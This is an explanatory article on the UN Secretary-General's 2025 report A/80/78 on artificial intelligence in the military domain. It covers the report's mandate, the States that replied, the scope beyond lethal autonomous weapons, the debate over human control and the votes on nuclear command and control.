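# The UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on artificial intelligence in the military domain (A/80/78): contents, observations and recommendations

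## How the report was requested, prepared and arranged

UN Secretary-General António Guterres submitted the report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* to the General Assembly on 5 June 2025. Its document number, A/80/78, marks it as a paper for the Assembly's eightieth session. Most of its 151 pages contain replies from governments and outside bodies to a request for their views. An eleven-page text precedes the replies, with a short introduction, a summary of what governments wrote and twelve paragraphs by Guterres himself. The report mainly covers military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) other than lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which are commonly described as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention.

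The report is a non-binding paper for governments to discuss, and it does not change the law of armed conflict.

Three parts of the UN were involved in the report: the General Assembly, its First Committee and the Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Each of the 193 member States has one vote in the Assembly. The First Committee, where every member State also has a seat, deals with disarmament and international security and votes on draft resolutions in that field before the Assembly does. UNODA, the part of the UN Secretariat that does the staff work on these subjects, collected the material for the report.

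### The request in resolution 79/239

The Netherlands and the Republic of Korea brought a draft resolution on military AI to the First Committee in October 2024. The United Nations' printed draft lists 22 sponsors, including the United States. By the day of the vote there were more than 60, according to the Dutch representative, whose remarks are reported in the UN press release *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. He also told the committee that the sponsors wanted the report to be a foundation for more detailed work later.

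The committee adopted the draft on 6 November 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. North Korea and Russia voted against; Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. The Assembly postponed its vote so that its budget committee could review the cost. The Assembly adopted the text as resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024, and the United Nations Digital Library gives the result as 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions. This was the Assembly's first resolution on the topic, according to UNODA's web page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. Earlier discussions had taken place in smaller groups of States outside the UN.

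Two paragraphs of the resolution, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), contain the request. In paragraph 7 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to

- seek the views of member and observer States on the opportunities and challenges that military AI poses for international peace and security, with a specific focus on areas other than LAWS;
- summarise those views in a substantive report;
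- catalogue existing and emerging normative proposals, meaning suggested rules, principles or standards of conduct, whether legally binding or not;
- annex the views themselves.

In paragraph 8 of its resolution, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to invite contributions from international and regional organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), civil society, scientists and industry, and to include these contributions in the report's annex in their original language.

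The committee voted separately on paragraphs 7 and 8. According to the United Nations record of its proceedings, Argentina and Israel voted against paragraph 7, and only Russia voted against paragraph 8.

The Assembly did not ask for the Secretary-General's own conclusions in either paragraph. The word "substantive" leaves him some room, but the listed tasks are to seek, summarise, catalogue and annex. Guterres added the closing section of A/80/78, including its recommendation of a dedicated UN process, on his own initiative. That section is therefore advice from the head of the Secretariat, not something the Assembly requested or States had agreed. The surveys of current initiatives and possible next steps also go beyond what paragraph 7 literally asks for, although their material came from the governments' replies.

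### How UNODA collected the views

On 12 February 2025 UNODA sent all member and observer States a note verbale, a formal diplomatic letter, which drew their attention to paragraph 7 and asked for their views. Further notes and letters went to the bodies the Assembly listed in paragraph 8. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published a briefing note to support States and later submitted its own contribution.

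The annexes reproduce all the submissions UNODA received by the deadline of 11 April 2025, 58 days after the first letter. Argentina's reply is dated 10 April. UNODA said it would post later submissions on its website in the language of submission. Its online Documents Library holds all the submissions, including late ones.

Translation was the main expense. In a budget statement of 12 November 2024, the United Nations estimated that documentation services for a 50,000-word document in all six official languages would cost $143,800. The outside contributions stayed in their original language, as the Assembly had specified.

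The Secretariat produced what the introduction to A/80/78 calls a "consolidated summary" of the governments' replies, offered "without prejudice to their individual positions". The second phrase, a standard diplomatic safeguard, means that the summary does not commit any State to anything. Each government keeps the position set out in its own reply, even where the summary has shortened that position, merged it with others or left part of it out. For example, the summary includes the Pact for the Future, a declaration that world leaders adopted in 2024, among the UN discussions that several States had noted. Argentina stated in its reply that it had formally disassociated itself from the Pact. The summary omits this reservation, but the safeguard preserves it.

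### The seven sections and two annexes

The United Nations report has 66 numbered paragraphs, spread very unevenly over its seven sections.

| Part | Paragraphs | Pages | Whose views |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Introduction | 1–3 | 4 | Secretariat, on procedure |
| II. Background | 4–5 | 4 | States, in summary |
| III. Opportunities and challenges | 6–25 | 4–7 | States, in summary |
| IV. Existing and emerging normative proposals | 26–37 | 7–9 | States, in summary |
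| V. Initiatives | 38–44 | 9–11 | States, in summary |
| VI. Next steps | 45–54 | 11–12 | States, in summary |
| VII. Observations and conclusions | 55–66 | 12–14 | The Secretary-General |
| Annex I | none | 15–93 | States and the European Union, in full |
| Annex II | none | 94–151 | Other contributors, in full |

The body of the report runs from page 4 to page 14, or 11 of 151 pages, and the annexes take up 137. Section III is the longest part of the body, with nearly a third of its paragraphs. The report summarizes the 79 pages of replies in Annex I in fewer than nine pages, so a position that a government argued over several pages may appear as half a sentence or one entry in a list.

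### Who replied

The contents list shows 50 contributions, counting each joint submission as one. Annex I contains those from 31 member States and the European Union. Annex II contains the other 18: one from the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, one from the ICRC, twelve from civil society, three from the scientific community and one from industry (Microsoft).

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) count 49 submissions, 31 of them from States, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). A recount of the report's contents list shows that the correct total is 50. They do not explain how they counted, but leaving out the European Union would give 49.

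Fifteen of the 31 governments were European, counting Russia. Nine were from Asia and the Middle East, among them China, India, Iran, Israel and Japan, and five were from Latin America. Oceania and Africa had one each, New Zealand and Egypt. Neither of the two observer States, the Holy See and Palestine, appears in the annex.

The number is small compared with the 73 States that replied when the Secretary-General asked for views on LAWS in 2024. Bruun and colleagues take the difference as a sign that States have more capacity to address autonomous weapons, or at least more developed positions on them. That is plausible, since governments had by then been discussing such weapons for more than a decade. But the number of replies is weak evidence for it, because a government that didn't reply may have had a position but lacked the staff to write a submission or missed the deadline.

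The replies did not follow the voting either. Russia sent its views although it had opposed the whole resolution. Argentina and Israel, which had voted against the paragraph containing the request, also replied, as did Egypt and Iran, which had abstained on it. Meanwhile, 11 of the 22 States listed on the original draft have no entry of their own in Annex I. Five of them are members of the European Union, which replied as a bloc. The other six are Brazil, Canada, Kenya, the Philippines, Türkiye and the United States.

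The absence of a United States submission from the annex is the most likely to attract comment, because the other four permanent members of the Security Council all replied. It shows only that UNODA had not received an American submission by 11 April 2025. Any later submission would be in the Documents Library instead, so the annex alone does not show that the United States declined to reply, or why it might have done so.

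### How to read the anonymous summary

Sections II to VI report opinions without naming the governments that hold them. They attribute views to "States", "many States", "numerous States", "several States" or "some States", and very often to no one, as in "it was noted", "it was suggested" and "the view was expressed". Section V names countries, but as hosts of conferences.

The report does not define these expressions. "Many" presumably means more than "several", but neither word is tied to a number, and "the view was expressed" may cover one government or a handful. Since 31 States replied, even an unqualified "States" can refer to no more than 31 governments, about one in six members of the UN. A sentence such as "States called for dialogue on AI in the military domain" therefore describes only the States that replied.

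The summary also leaves out a large part of the annexes. Its stated basis is the submissions of member and observer States, and Guterres repeated this the following month in a separate United Nations report, *Current developments in science and technology* (2025), where he described A/80/78 as prepared from those States' views. (The same passage dates resolution 79/239 to 12 December 2024, but the resolution itself is dated 24 December.) The arguments of the ICRC, the campaign groups, the university researchers and Microsoft are therefore available only in Annex II. Any of their concerns that also appear in the summary are there because a government raised them too.

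Readers can often identify the probable source of a view in the summary by comparing it with the replies in Annex I. Argentina's reply, which is the first in the annex and less than two pages long, contains two such matches. Paragraph 46 of the summary ends with the view, not attributed to any government, that "the premature introduction of regulations should be avoided". Argentina's list of principles on which it thought any policy should rest begins with avoiding certain "general or premature regulations". Paragraph 27 ends with the suggestion that efforts in this area "should clearly distinguish between lethal and non-lethal uses", and Argentina's next principle is that "a clear distinction should be made between lethal and non-lethal uses".

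Argentina is therefore the likely source of both sentences, though another government may also have made the same point in similar words. Only a search of all 31 replies would show whether one did.

The summary in paragraph 46 also broadens Argentina's position. Argentina objected to regulations "that limit the independent development of legitimate defensive technologies". The summary omits that qualification and doesn't name the State, so it reads like a warning against early regulation of any sort.

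This method can identify a government only when the wording is distinctive. Argentina also warned of a lower threshold for the use of force, and paragraph 17 of the summary contains the same concern. But the preamble of resolution 79/239 contains it too, in nearly the same terms, so any government that had read the resolution before replying could have taken the phrase from it.

Paragraph 31 is a better candidate for attribution to a particular country. It records the view that States should not seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, and should ensure that the technology does not become a tool for invasion or for "pursuing hegemony". Opposition to hegemony is a familiar theme of Chinese diplomacy, so China's reply, which begins on page 21, should be checked first. The theme alone does not prove authorship, so Iran's reply (page 42) and Russia's (page 72) should also be checked before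 the sentence is attributed to any country.

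## What the report covers beyond lethal autonomous weapons

When governments wrote their replies in early 2025, they had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems or of the wider field of AI in the military domain.

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in Geneva, adopted a description of them by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article by Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, sets out the wording. In this description, such a system combines one or more weapons with technological components "operating together". It can identify, select and engage (attack) a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

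The group's chair called this a "working characterization", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Türkiye stated for the record that it was descriptive and did not prejudge later understandings, so it is weaker than a legal definition. It also depends on what a system can do. The chair explained that the system's intended purpose or primary function makes no difference.

AI in the military domain still has no agreed definition, and the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), A/80/78, doesn't offer one. States noted only that the issue was broader than LAWS and included "a wider range of capabilities" (para. 5), and they listed common definitions as a subject for future talks (para. 49). The ICRC has a usable description: the use of AI in military systems and operations, including autonomous weapons, decision-support systems,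 cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis.

By that description, LAWS are one of several military uses of AI. However, the 2026 characterization of LAWS does not mention AI, so a weapon that finds and attacks targets with simple sensors and fixed rules could meet it without using AI.

### Why the Assembly looked beyond LAWS

Governments already had a forum for autonomous weapons, which they began discussing in 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that prohibits or restricts particular kinds of weapon. The parties to the Convention, which now number 128, set up the GGE in 2016, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). In November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons but left its legal status open, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*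 (2026).

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) also had a separate report. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on them in resolution 78/241 of December 2023, and the ICRC submitted *Autonomous weapons* in response. Guterres published the results in 2024 as document A/79/88, and a footnote to paragraph 50 of A/80/78 refers readers to it for States' positions. A second general request for views on LAWS a year later would have produced much the same replies.

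Other military uses of AI had received far less attention. UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* describes LAWS as an "important yet narrow" field to which multilateral talks had been limited until recently. In its submission, AutoNorms, a research project at the University of Southern Denmark, argued that the GGE had concentrated on the "tail-end of the targeting process", meaning the weapon itself, and had neglected the software that helps people decide what to attack.

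The General Assembly asked for a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), but States did not take this to exclude LAWS. Paragraph 16 lists "increasing autonomy and loss of human control" among States' main concerns, especially when armed forces use force. Paragraph 49 lists "autonomy in the use of force" as a possible priority for future dialogue. Several States wanted LAWS included in any discussion of military AI. The ICRC agreed in its submission, arguing that treating LAWS separately could leave gaps in the rules.

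### Three invented cases

Three invented examples help to show where the boundary lies.

An army might use software to predict which trucks will break down and to schedule their repairs. This is AI in the military domain, and paragraph 11 of the report mentions both predictive maintenance and logistics. The software isn't a lethal autonomous weapon, because it doesn't find, choose or attack anything. It still carries risk, since an enemy who tampered with its data could keep working vehicles in the workshop.

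A drone falls within the 2026 characterization if it flies to an area, finds a vehicle matching a stored description and destroys it, killing the crew, with no operator intervening. It would still qualify if a commander had restricted it to tanks before launch. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a system still counts when people name a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to attack. He distinguished this from cases where personnel have themselves identified a particular formation. By implication, a drone sent against such a formation could fall outside the characterization. The drone described here is therefore mainly a matter for the GGE, although the concerns about autonomy in A/80/78 also apply to it.

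The third example is software that collects drone footage, phone signals and other data, ranks possible targets and sends the list to an officer, who approves or rejects each one. This is a decision-support system, which analyses data or recommends actions but leaves the decision to a person. Because the officer reviews each target before any attack, the system is not a lethal autonomous weapon as the term is ordinarily understood.

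It is the hardest of the three to classify because the answer depends on what the officer does. In an eight-hour shift, an officer has half an hour for each name on a list of 16, but only one minute for each on a list of 480. The software is the same and a human approves every strike in both cases, but with 480 names the officer can do little more than read the recommendation.

Three of the submissions from organizations other than governments deal with this problem. The ICRC describes how a person might launch an attack solely on the basis of a system's output, "effectively serving as a human rubber stamp" instead of assessing whether the attack is lawful. It links this to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine even when other information casts doubt on it. *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, by the Canadian peace research institute Project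 Ploughshares, discusses Lavender and Gospel, targeting tools that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. The institute argues that these tools count as decision support because a human is "technically required" to approve the targets, but that outsiders know little about how often anyone rejects a recommendation.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2025), a group of experts in robotics, law and related fields, went further, arguing that faster and larger-scale target generation makes human judgment impossible or "de facto, meaningless". It also doubted the link between fast targeting and military success, and argued that armed forces' supposed need to generate targets quickly to gain an advantage in decision-making feeds an arms race.

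These are arguments about how people are likely to behave, and the submissions contain no measurements of officers at work. Knowing the rejection rate, as Ploughshares wants to, would help but would not be conclusive, because an officer who rejects one recommendation in a hundred may have excellent software or may have stopped checking.

The three bodies also recommend different things. The ICRC accepts decision-support systems that inform but do not replace human judgment, and wants armed forces to consider designing some of them specifically to protect civilians. Ploughshares asks for norms, regulations and training. ICRAC says armed forces must not use AI in targeting insofar as its use is shown to be contrary to international law.

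One further difficulty with classification comes from the GGE's wording. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components. The final text uses the looser phrase "operating together". The chair considered the two equivalent, but the EJIL: Talk! article doubts this because, in a network of sensors, analytical software and weapons, the parts that identify and attack a target may change from one moment to the next. If the target-ranking software could pass its list straight to a weapon, the combination might count as a lethal autonomous weapon even if an officer approved every strike, because the test is what the combination is capable of doing. The article adds that States might therefore have to include such software in the legal reviews of new weapons required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the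 Geneva Conventions.

The other difficulty is that Argentina's proposed distinction between lethal and non-lethal uses doesn't clearly classify software that ranks targets. Argentina counted "support for intelligence processing" among the valuable, mainly non-lethal applications. Target-ranking software processes intelligence, but people die as a result of its output.

The first six sections of A/80/78 never use the term "decision-support system". States came close in paragraph 8, where they stressed that AI tools should not replace human decision-making, and in paragraph 49, which refers to AI systems that "directly support combat operations". After the UN talks in Geneva in June 2026, the Asser Institute (2026), a legal research centre that took part, reported growing recognition that decision-support systems raise distinct and urgent questions.

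### The opportunities States described

States regarded speed as a chief advantage of AI, both in analysing information and in making decisions. They also mentioned scale, where AI could act as a "force multiplier" by letting a small staff examine far more material than it could by hand. Several States expected AI to improve efficiency, accuracy and precision.

The report also covers military uses of AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. In intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, AI can search large bodies of data for signs of a threat, and commanders can use the results to understand the battlefield and choose more precise operations. In cyberdefence, it can detect intrusions, including attacks on critical infrastructure such as power networks. It can also support routine administrative work, including procurement, resource allocation, simulation and training.

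The claims about protecting civilians rest on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions are the steps attackers must take to avoid or reduce civilian harm. All three depend on knowing who and what is near the target. Several States argued that AI could improve that knowledge and reduce human error. AI could also help to investigate civilian casualties and hold those responsible to account.

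The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because better information protects civilians only if someone looks for the relevant facts and acts on them. As a practical example, the ICRC's submission cites its recommendation that forces fighting in cities use open online sources to learn where civilians and civilian buildings are. A system that searched only for enemy fighters could be fast and accurate without supplying that information.

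States also saw uses outside combat. Several suggested that AI could help monitor and verify arms control agreements. Other suggested uses were supporting peacekeeping missions through planning, logistics and ceasefire monitoring, disposing of unexploded ordnance in place of soldiers, and supporting search and rescue in remote areas. Better awareness of an opponent's actions might also calm a crisis.

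### The risks, by mechanism

The first concern in paragraph 16 is that AI accelerates the "observe, orient, decide, act loop", the cycle in which a military force sees something, interprets it, chooses a response and carries it out. A faster cycle leaves less time to discover that the first interpretation was wrong. If both sides in a crisis have shortened theirs, a false alarm can lead to a response and a counter-response before anyone has checked it. States warned that this could cause misunderstanding, miscalculation and unintended escalation, and lower the threshold for the use of force. These warnings conflict with the hope that AI might calm a crisis. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether commanders use the time they save to check the information or to act sooner.

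A second group of risks concerns who has the technology. Several States feared an arms race, and several worried that AI capabilities could reach non-State actors such as armed groups, in some cases for use in developing weapons of mass destruction. According to paragraph 18, no multilateral framework controls the proliferation of weapons that integrate AI. States also mentioned deepening technological asymmetries between countries and a possible shift of advantage from defence to attack. A government that expects attackers to have the advantage has a reason to arm early, which gives its neighbours a reason to do the same.

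The longest list covers technical failures, such as design flaws, malfunctions, behaviour outside the intended limits, and bias, including gender bias. It also includes data poisoning, which means deliberately corrupting the data a system learns from so that it learns the wrong lesson. Several States also raised the "black box" problem, in which people may be unable to see how a complex system reached its result, making faults harder to find.

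The ICRC explained that war makes these problems worse because a system learns from past data, while an enemy changes tactics to avoid acting as expected. Data that represented the conflict well in its first week may be misleading a month later, and the system may then need retraining even without tampering or component failure.

Excessive trust in machines is a separate problem, since a person can rely too heavily on a system that is working as designed. States and outside contributors gave different causes for it. Paragraph 19 describes automation bias as "resulting from insufficiently trained human operators". The ICRC considered it particularly pronounced under pressure and stress, and AutoNorms linked it to speed and to systems that narrow the user's choices. Better training may be enough if poor training is the cause, but if the cause is lack of time, a well-trained officer with one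 minute per target will have much the same trouble.

Finally, States and non-State actors could use AI to attack others' computer systems or spread false information, including deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images, video or sound). Several States mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and foresaw destabilizing effects, including interference in elections. The same techniques also appear among the report's opportunities, as ways to detect intrusions and identify AI-generated falsehoods. A tool that finds weaknesses in software can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them.

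### Fewer errors and target selection errors

In paragraph 7 of the report, several States referred to AI's potential for "a lower error probability in comparison with humans", while paragraph 19 lists "target selection errors" among the risks. Neither paragraph contains a figure, a study, a named system or an example from a conflict, and the summary does not compare the two claims. This is within the mandate, since the Assembly had asked for a summary of views, but A/80/78 does not establish whether AI makes fewer targeting mistakes than people do.

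Both statements could be true. In an invented example, officers working by hand select 100 targets and get 10 wrong, while officers with software select 1,000 and get 50 wrong. The error rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, but the number of wrongly chosen targets rises from 10 to 50. The number rises because officers with software select many more targets, and States counted that scale as an advantage.

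ICRAC objected that targeting systems learn from loosely defined categories such as "operatives" or "affiliates" of an armed group. Software might classify people as affiliates very consistently, and a test against that label would show high accuracy. But the test would not show whether those people were lawful targets, which the principle of distinction requires attackers to determine.

### The life-cycle approach and technical principles

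In paragraph 27, States said they wanted an approach that was flexible, balanced, realistic, incremental and precautionary. These qualities can conflict, and the summary does not rank them. For example, a precautionary government might hold back a system until tests had shown it to be safe, while one that preferred an incremental approach might field it with a few limits and adjust them later.

Two other parts of the approach are more definite. The first is that governance should cover the entire life cycle of AI, from before design through development, testing, procurement and use to decommissioning. The United Nations report on science and technology that Guterres issued the following month calls this a "whole-of-life approach", which it explains as identifying different points at which to intervene. For the target-ranking software, a design decision about what counts as a target may matter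 more than anything the officer does later, and a rule that applied only to the moment of attack would not cover that decision.

Secondly, rules should depend on how armed forces use AI, not on the technology itself. The same image-recognition program can count trucks in an army's own depot or pick out enemy trucks for attack. A restriction on image recognition would affect both uses, whereas a restriction based on use could allow the counting and set strict conditions for the targeting. The drawback is that someone has to notice when the use changes, because the program may look the same.

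Paragraph 36 adds a list of technical principles. Security is meant to protect a system against outside threats such as data poisoning. Clear operational boundaries and well-defined use cases should keep a system out of conditions it was not prepared for. Explainability and traceability would let people understand a result and trace it to its source. The list also includes privacy protection, fairness and transparency.

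In paragraph 37, several States emphasized testing throughout a system's life cycle, which fits the ICRC's warning about data going out of date. The paragraph also lists adequate training for personnel, continued monitoring of performance, and measures to disable a system securely when it is retired. It also highlights training data that "enables full compliance with international law". That is a demanding standard for data to meet. The ICRC's position is that the humans who use a system must comply with the law, and a data set cannot replace their legal judgment.

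States did not say how much testing is enough, what error rate would be acceptable or who should check. The ICRC's preliminary recommendations on decision support address many of the same points and add after-action reviews, in which a force examines a completed operation. Such a review would need a record of what the software recommended, what the officer knew and how long the officer took to decide. Traceability could supply that record, but paragraph 36 mentions "transparency" without specifying who outside the armed force concerned would be allowed to see the record.

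## The Secretary-General's own observations on human control, law and weapons

The United Nations report ends with twelve paragraphs by Guterres. The first seven (55 to 61) deal with AI and its military uses, and the other five with what States should do next. He mostly stated his positions without arguing for them, so many of the reasons for and against them come from the replies in the annexes.

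### Peaceful uses and human responsibility (paragraphs 55 and 56)

In paragraph 55, the most hopeful of the seven, Guterres wrote that AI could affect "every facet of our lives" and that its peaceful use could help countries reach the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on issues such as poverty and health. Several States had also said that AI should serve peaceful purposes. Iran wanted future UN texts to replace "responsible application" with "peaceful application", though it accepted that armed forces could use AI peacefully.

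Military AI depends on cobalt, lithium and rare earths, which Africa has in abundance. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, a body of the African Union, cautioned that mining has at times fuelled conflict there. Civilian AI runs on much the same hardware, so peaceful uses may also contribute to such conflict. The Commission asked for strict oversight of extraction and a fair share of the benefits.

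In paragraph 56, Guterres accepted that AI might make military operations more accurate and reduce human error, but he named "the maintenance of human responsibility and accountability" as the chief challenge. States broadly agreed, and South Korea wrote that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines". Russia said the official who assigns a system's task and orders its use is responsible for that use, while developers and manufacturers are responsible for their own decisions.

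Pakistan warned that commanders could blame the AI when something goes wrong, which would complicate war crimes investigations. Serbia said that no explicit rules assign responsibility for what AI does.

The principle that humans are always responsible also doesn't establish which human is responsible. Suppose that software marks a family's car as a military vehicle because its training data were poor, and an officer with one minute to check approves the strike. The officer made the decision but could not have found the fault, and the engineer who chose the data did not decide to attack anyone. Norway wants authority over a system and responsibility for its use to be "unambiguously determined" in advance, and France wants formal chains of responsibility for command, control and execution to be set up beforehand. Either measure would identify someone to answer for the strike, but that person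 might have had no real chance to prevent it.

### International law (paragraph 57)

In resolution 79/239, the General Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of AI. Guterres called this affirmation "an important baseline". He added that important questions about how the law applies were unresolved, but did not list them.

His paraphrase is broader than the Assembly's text. The Assembly affirmed that international law "applies to matters governed by it" that occur during the life cycle, which leaves open which matters the law governs. For example, a company may train an image-recognition model in peacetime, before any army has shown an interest in it. Training is a stage in the life cycle, but the law of armed conflict may not yet apply to it.

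States' replies show more disagreement than the report's summary of their views suggests. According to the summary, States recalled the Assembly's affirmation (para. 28) and assured the UN that their use of military AI complied with international law (para. 29). Iran, however, considered it premature to assert that international law applies fully to AI, an objection missing from paragraph 28. Russia wrote that its armed forces "adhere strictly" to international humanitarian law, while Ukraine wrote that Russia had "systematically violated" that law during its invasion. The United Kingdom stated more cautiously that its forces "always seek to abide" by their legal obligations. The assurances in paragraph 29 are self-assessments, which the Assembly had not asked the Secretariat to check.

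A State can be sure that it is complying with the law in easy cases, since a deliberate attack on civilians is unlawful whatever software the attacker uses. Russia considered existing law generally sufficient, saw no convincing reason to update it and asked for it to be implemented in good faith.

Good faith may not be enough. Switzerland warned in its reply that "overly permissive legal interpretations", such as a broader definition of a lawful target or a higher threshold for acceptable civilian harm, could become part of a system's design or training data. To take an invented example, two armies use software that refers planned attacks to a lawyer, one at five expected civilian deaths and the other at twenty. Both armies could claim to respect proportionality, and few outsiders would see the setting. A misreading of the rule built into software affects attacks wherever the army uses it,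 not just those under one commander's authority.

Several States stressed legal reviews of new weapons as a safeguard. France added that reviewers must adapt their methods to AI and repeat the review when new components might significantly change a weapon's effects. However, each State reviews its own weapons, so a weapon could pass because the reviewers interpret the law permissively.

### The use of force (paragraph 58)

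Guterres saw potential benefits for civilians and combatants, but wrote that reported uses of AI in current conflicts raised concerns about human control and about "facilitating hostilities in densely populated areas". He named no conflict, army or system. UNRIC, a UN information centre, later said A/80/78 listed battlefield uses of AI, including tools that recommend strikes and databases that link people to armed groups. That list is not in the report's 66 numbered paragraphs, so Guterres did not offer it himself.

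He ended the paragraph by saying that machines with "the power and discretion to take human lives" are "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". Here he returned to lethal autonomous weapons, which the Assembly had largely set aside. Egypt had called them the most pressing threat to peace among military uses of AI.

Guterres gave no argument for the judgement. Several States did, noting that AI could leave less scope for compassion, moral reasoning and human judgement (para. 22). Russia took nearly the opposite view, arguing that AI-based weapons could reduce mistakes caused by operators' mental or physical state or their "moral, religious or ethical beliefs". It also argued that appeals to humanity and the public conscience could not by themselves justify a ban.

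If a machine killed fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same circumstances, prohibiting it would lead to more civilian deaths. A/80/78 contains no evidence that such a machine exists. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons that target people directly to be ethically unacceptable, as well as likely to lead to violations of the law. The ethical objection would still apply if the machines improved, but anyone who relies on it must accept that some people might die as a result. Guterres did not address that trade-off.

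The word "discretion" is also unclear, because paragraph 58 gives no test for when a weapon has it. A landmine kills without a human deciding at that moment to kill, but it doesn't choose its victim. A drone that compares vehicles with a stored description is somewhere between a landmine and a soldier.

### The dispute over "meaningful human control"

Guterres wrote of "human control" and avoided two longer phrases that divided States, "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human control and judgment". According to paragraph 34, many States wanted human control at all times, and some used these longer phrases. Others thought the concepts were not defined well enough. One unattributed view was that "meaningful human control" could hamper legitimate research or unduly restrict military AI.

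Norway, Mexico and Peru all supported meaningful human control. Peru wanted it over every decision involving the use of force, and Mexico wanted it throughout the technology's life cycle. Norway said that in practice this control would require an interface that lets operators identify unintended consequences and correct a system that is behaving wrongly.

Switzerland preferred the context-appropriate version, which it applied to critical military decisions "from the board room to the battlefield". The Netherlands used similar words and argued that more human control does not guarantee more responsible AI. It wanted to set the degree of control case by case, according to factors such as the operational context and the need to function in hostile environments. For example, a ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to incoming missiles, and requiring an officer to approve each shot could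 endanger them without protecting anyone else. The United Kingdom wrote of "context-appropriate human involvement", which would vary with the system and its use.

Germany proposed a "framework of human control" that would set clear boundaries within which an algorithm may operate and include an element of human judgement. Indonesia wanted effective and meaningful control but conceded that the concept had not yet answered the legal, moral, technical and regulatory questions. It called for agreement on what "meaningful" entails in practice.

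Russia rejected both phrases, arguing that they generally had no legal bearing and only politicized the discussion. It still regarded human control as an important limitation, and listed methods that include restricting a weapon's targets, area and operating time, and being able to deactivate it. Supporters of meaningful human control could accept much of that list, but they might object to Russia's statement in the same reply that either a human operator or "an upper-level control system" should be able to intervene. Read literally, this would allow one machine to supervise another, although Russia also insisted that humans remain responsible for decisions to use force.

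The practical disagreement is about whether there should be a minimum that applies everywhere. If the officer must approve 480 targets in a shift, critics can cite the word "meaningful" to argue that one minute per target is too little, while the army can cite "context-appropriate" to answer that the speed of the battle is part of the context. Without an agreed test, neither phrase establishes how many minutes would be enough. Egypt also warned that, although governments claim their doctrine preserves human control, some may be tempted to make their weapons more autonomous, a risk that exists under either phrase.

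### Nuclear weapons (paragraph 59)

Guterres wrote that only eliminating nuclear weapons would eliminate their risks. He urged all States that possess them to agree that, until then, humans, not machines, should make any decision on their use.

Pakistan gave the fullest argument for this in its reply. It argued that nuclear deterrence depends on human rationality, perception and political judgement, and that reducing the human role could increase the risk of automatic or accidental escalation. It also warned that malfunctioning or manipulated early-warning systems could start a conflict.

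States had already referred, in paragraph 24, to a commitment by "certain nuclear-weapon States". Japan's reply identifies them as the United States, the United Kingdom and France, which committed at the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

China's position was less consistent. According to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), it did not sign the Blueprint for Action, a 2024 summit declaration with almost the same wording. Two months later, President Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024).

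Guterres's request is narrower than the promise three nuclear powers had already made, because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. If a president personally ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles, a human would still have made the decision, as Guterres asks in paragraph 59.

The UN General Assembly addressed the wider problem in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, on 1 December 2025. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive information and send orders. It also urged nuclear-weapon States to publish policies affirming that AI in these systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons.

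The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Assembly then adopted it by 118 to 9, also with 44 abstentions, and a United Nations press release lists six nuclear-armed States among the nine opponents. All the nuclear-weapon States either opposed the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school. If that means all nine nuclear-armed States, the other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

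The table lists these votes with each State's recent statements. Most of the statements come from the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

| State | Recent statement on human control | Vote on resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026: a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the President's decisions | Against |
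| Russia | 2026: human involvement and judgement play a decisive role | Against |
| United Kingdom | April 2025: human political control at all times | Against |
| France | 2026: recalled its 2022 commitment | Against |
| China | November 2025: all relevant weapons systems under human control | Abstained (implied) |
| India | February 2026: decisions will remain under human control | Abstained (implied) |
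| Pakistan | April 2025: supports meaningful human control over decisions on use | Abstained (implied) |
| Israel | None in the fact sheet | Against |
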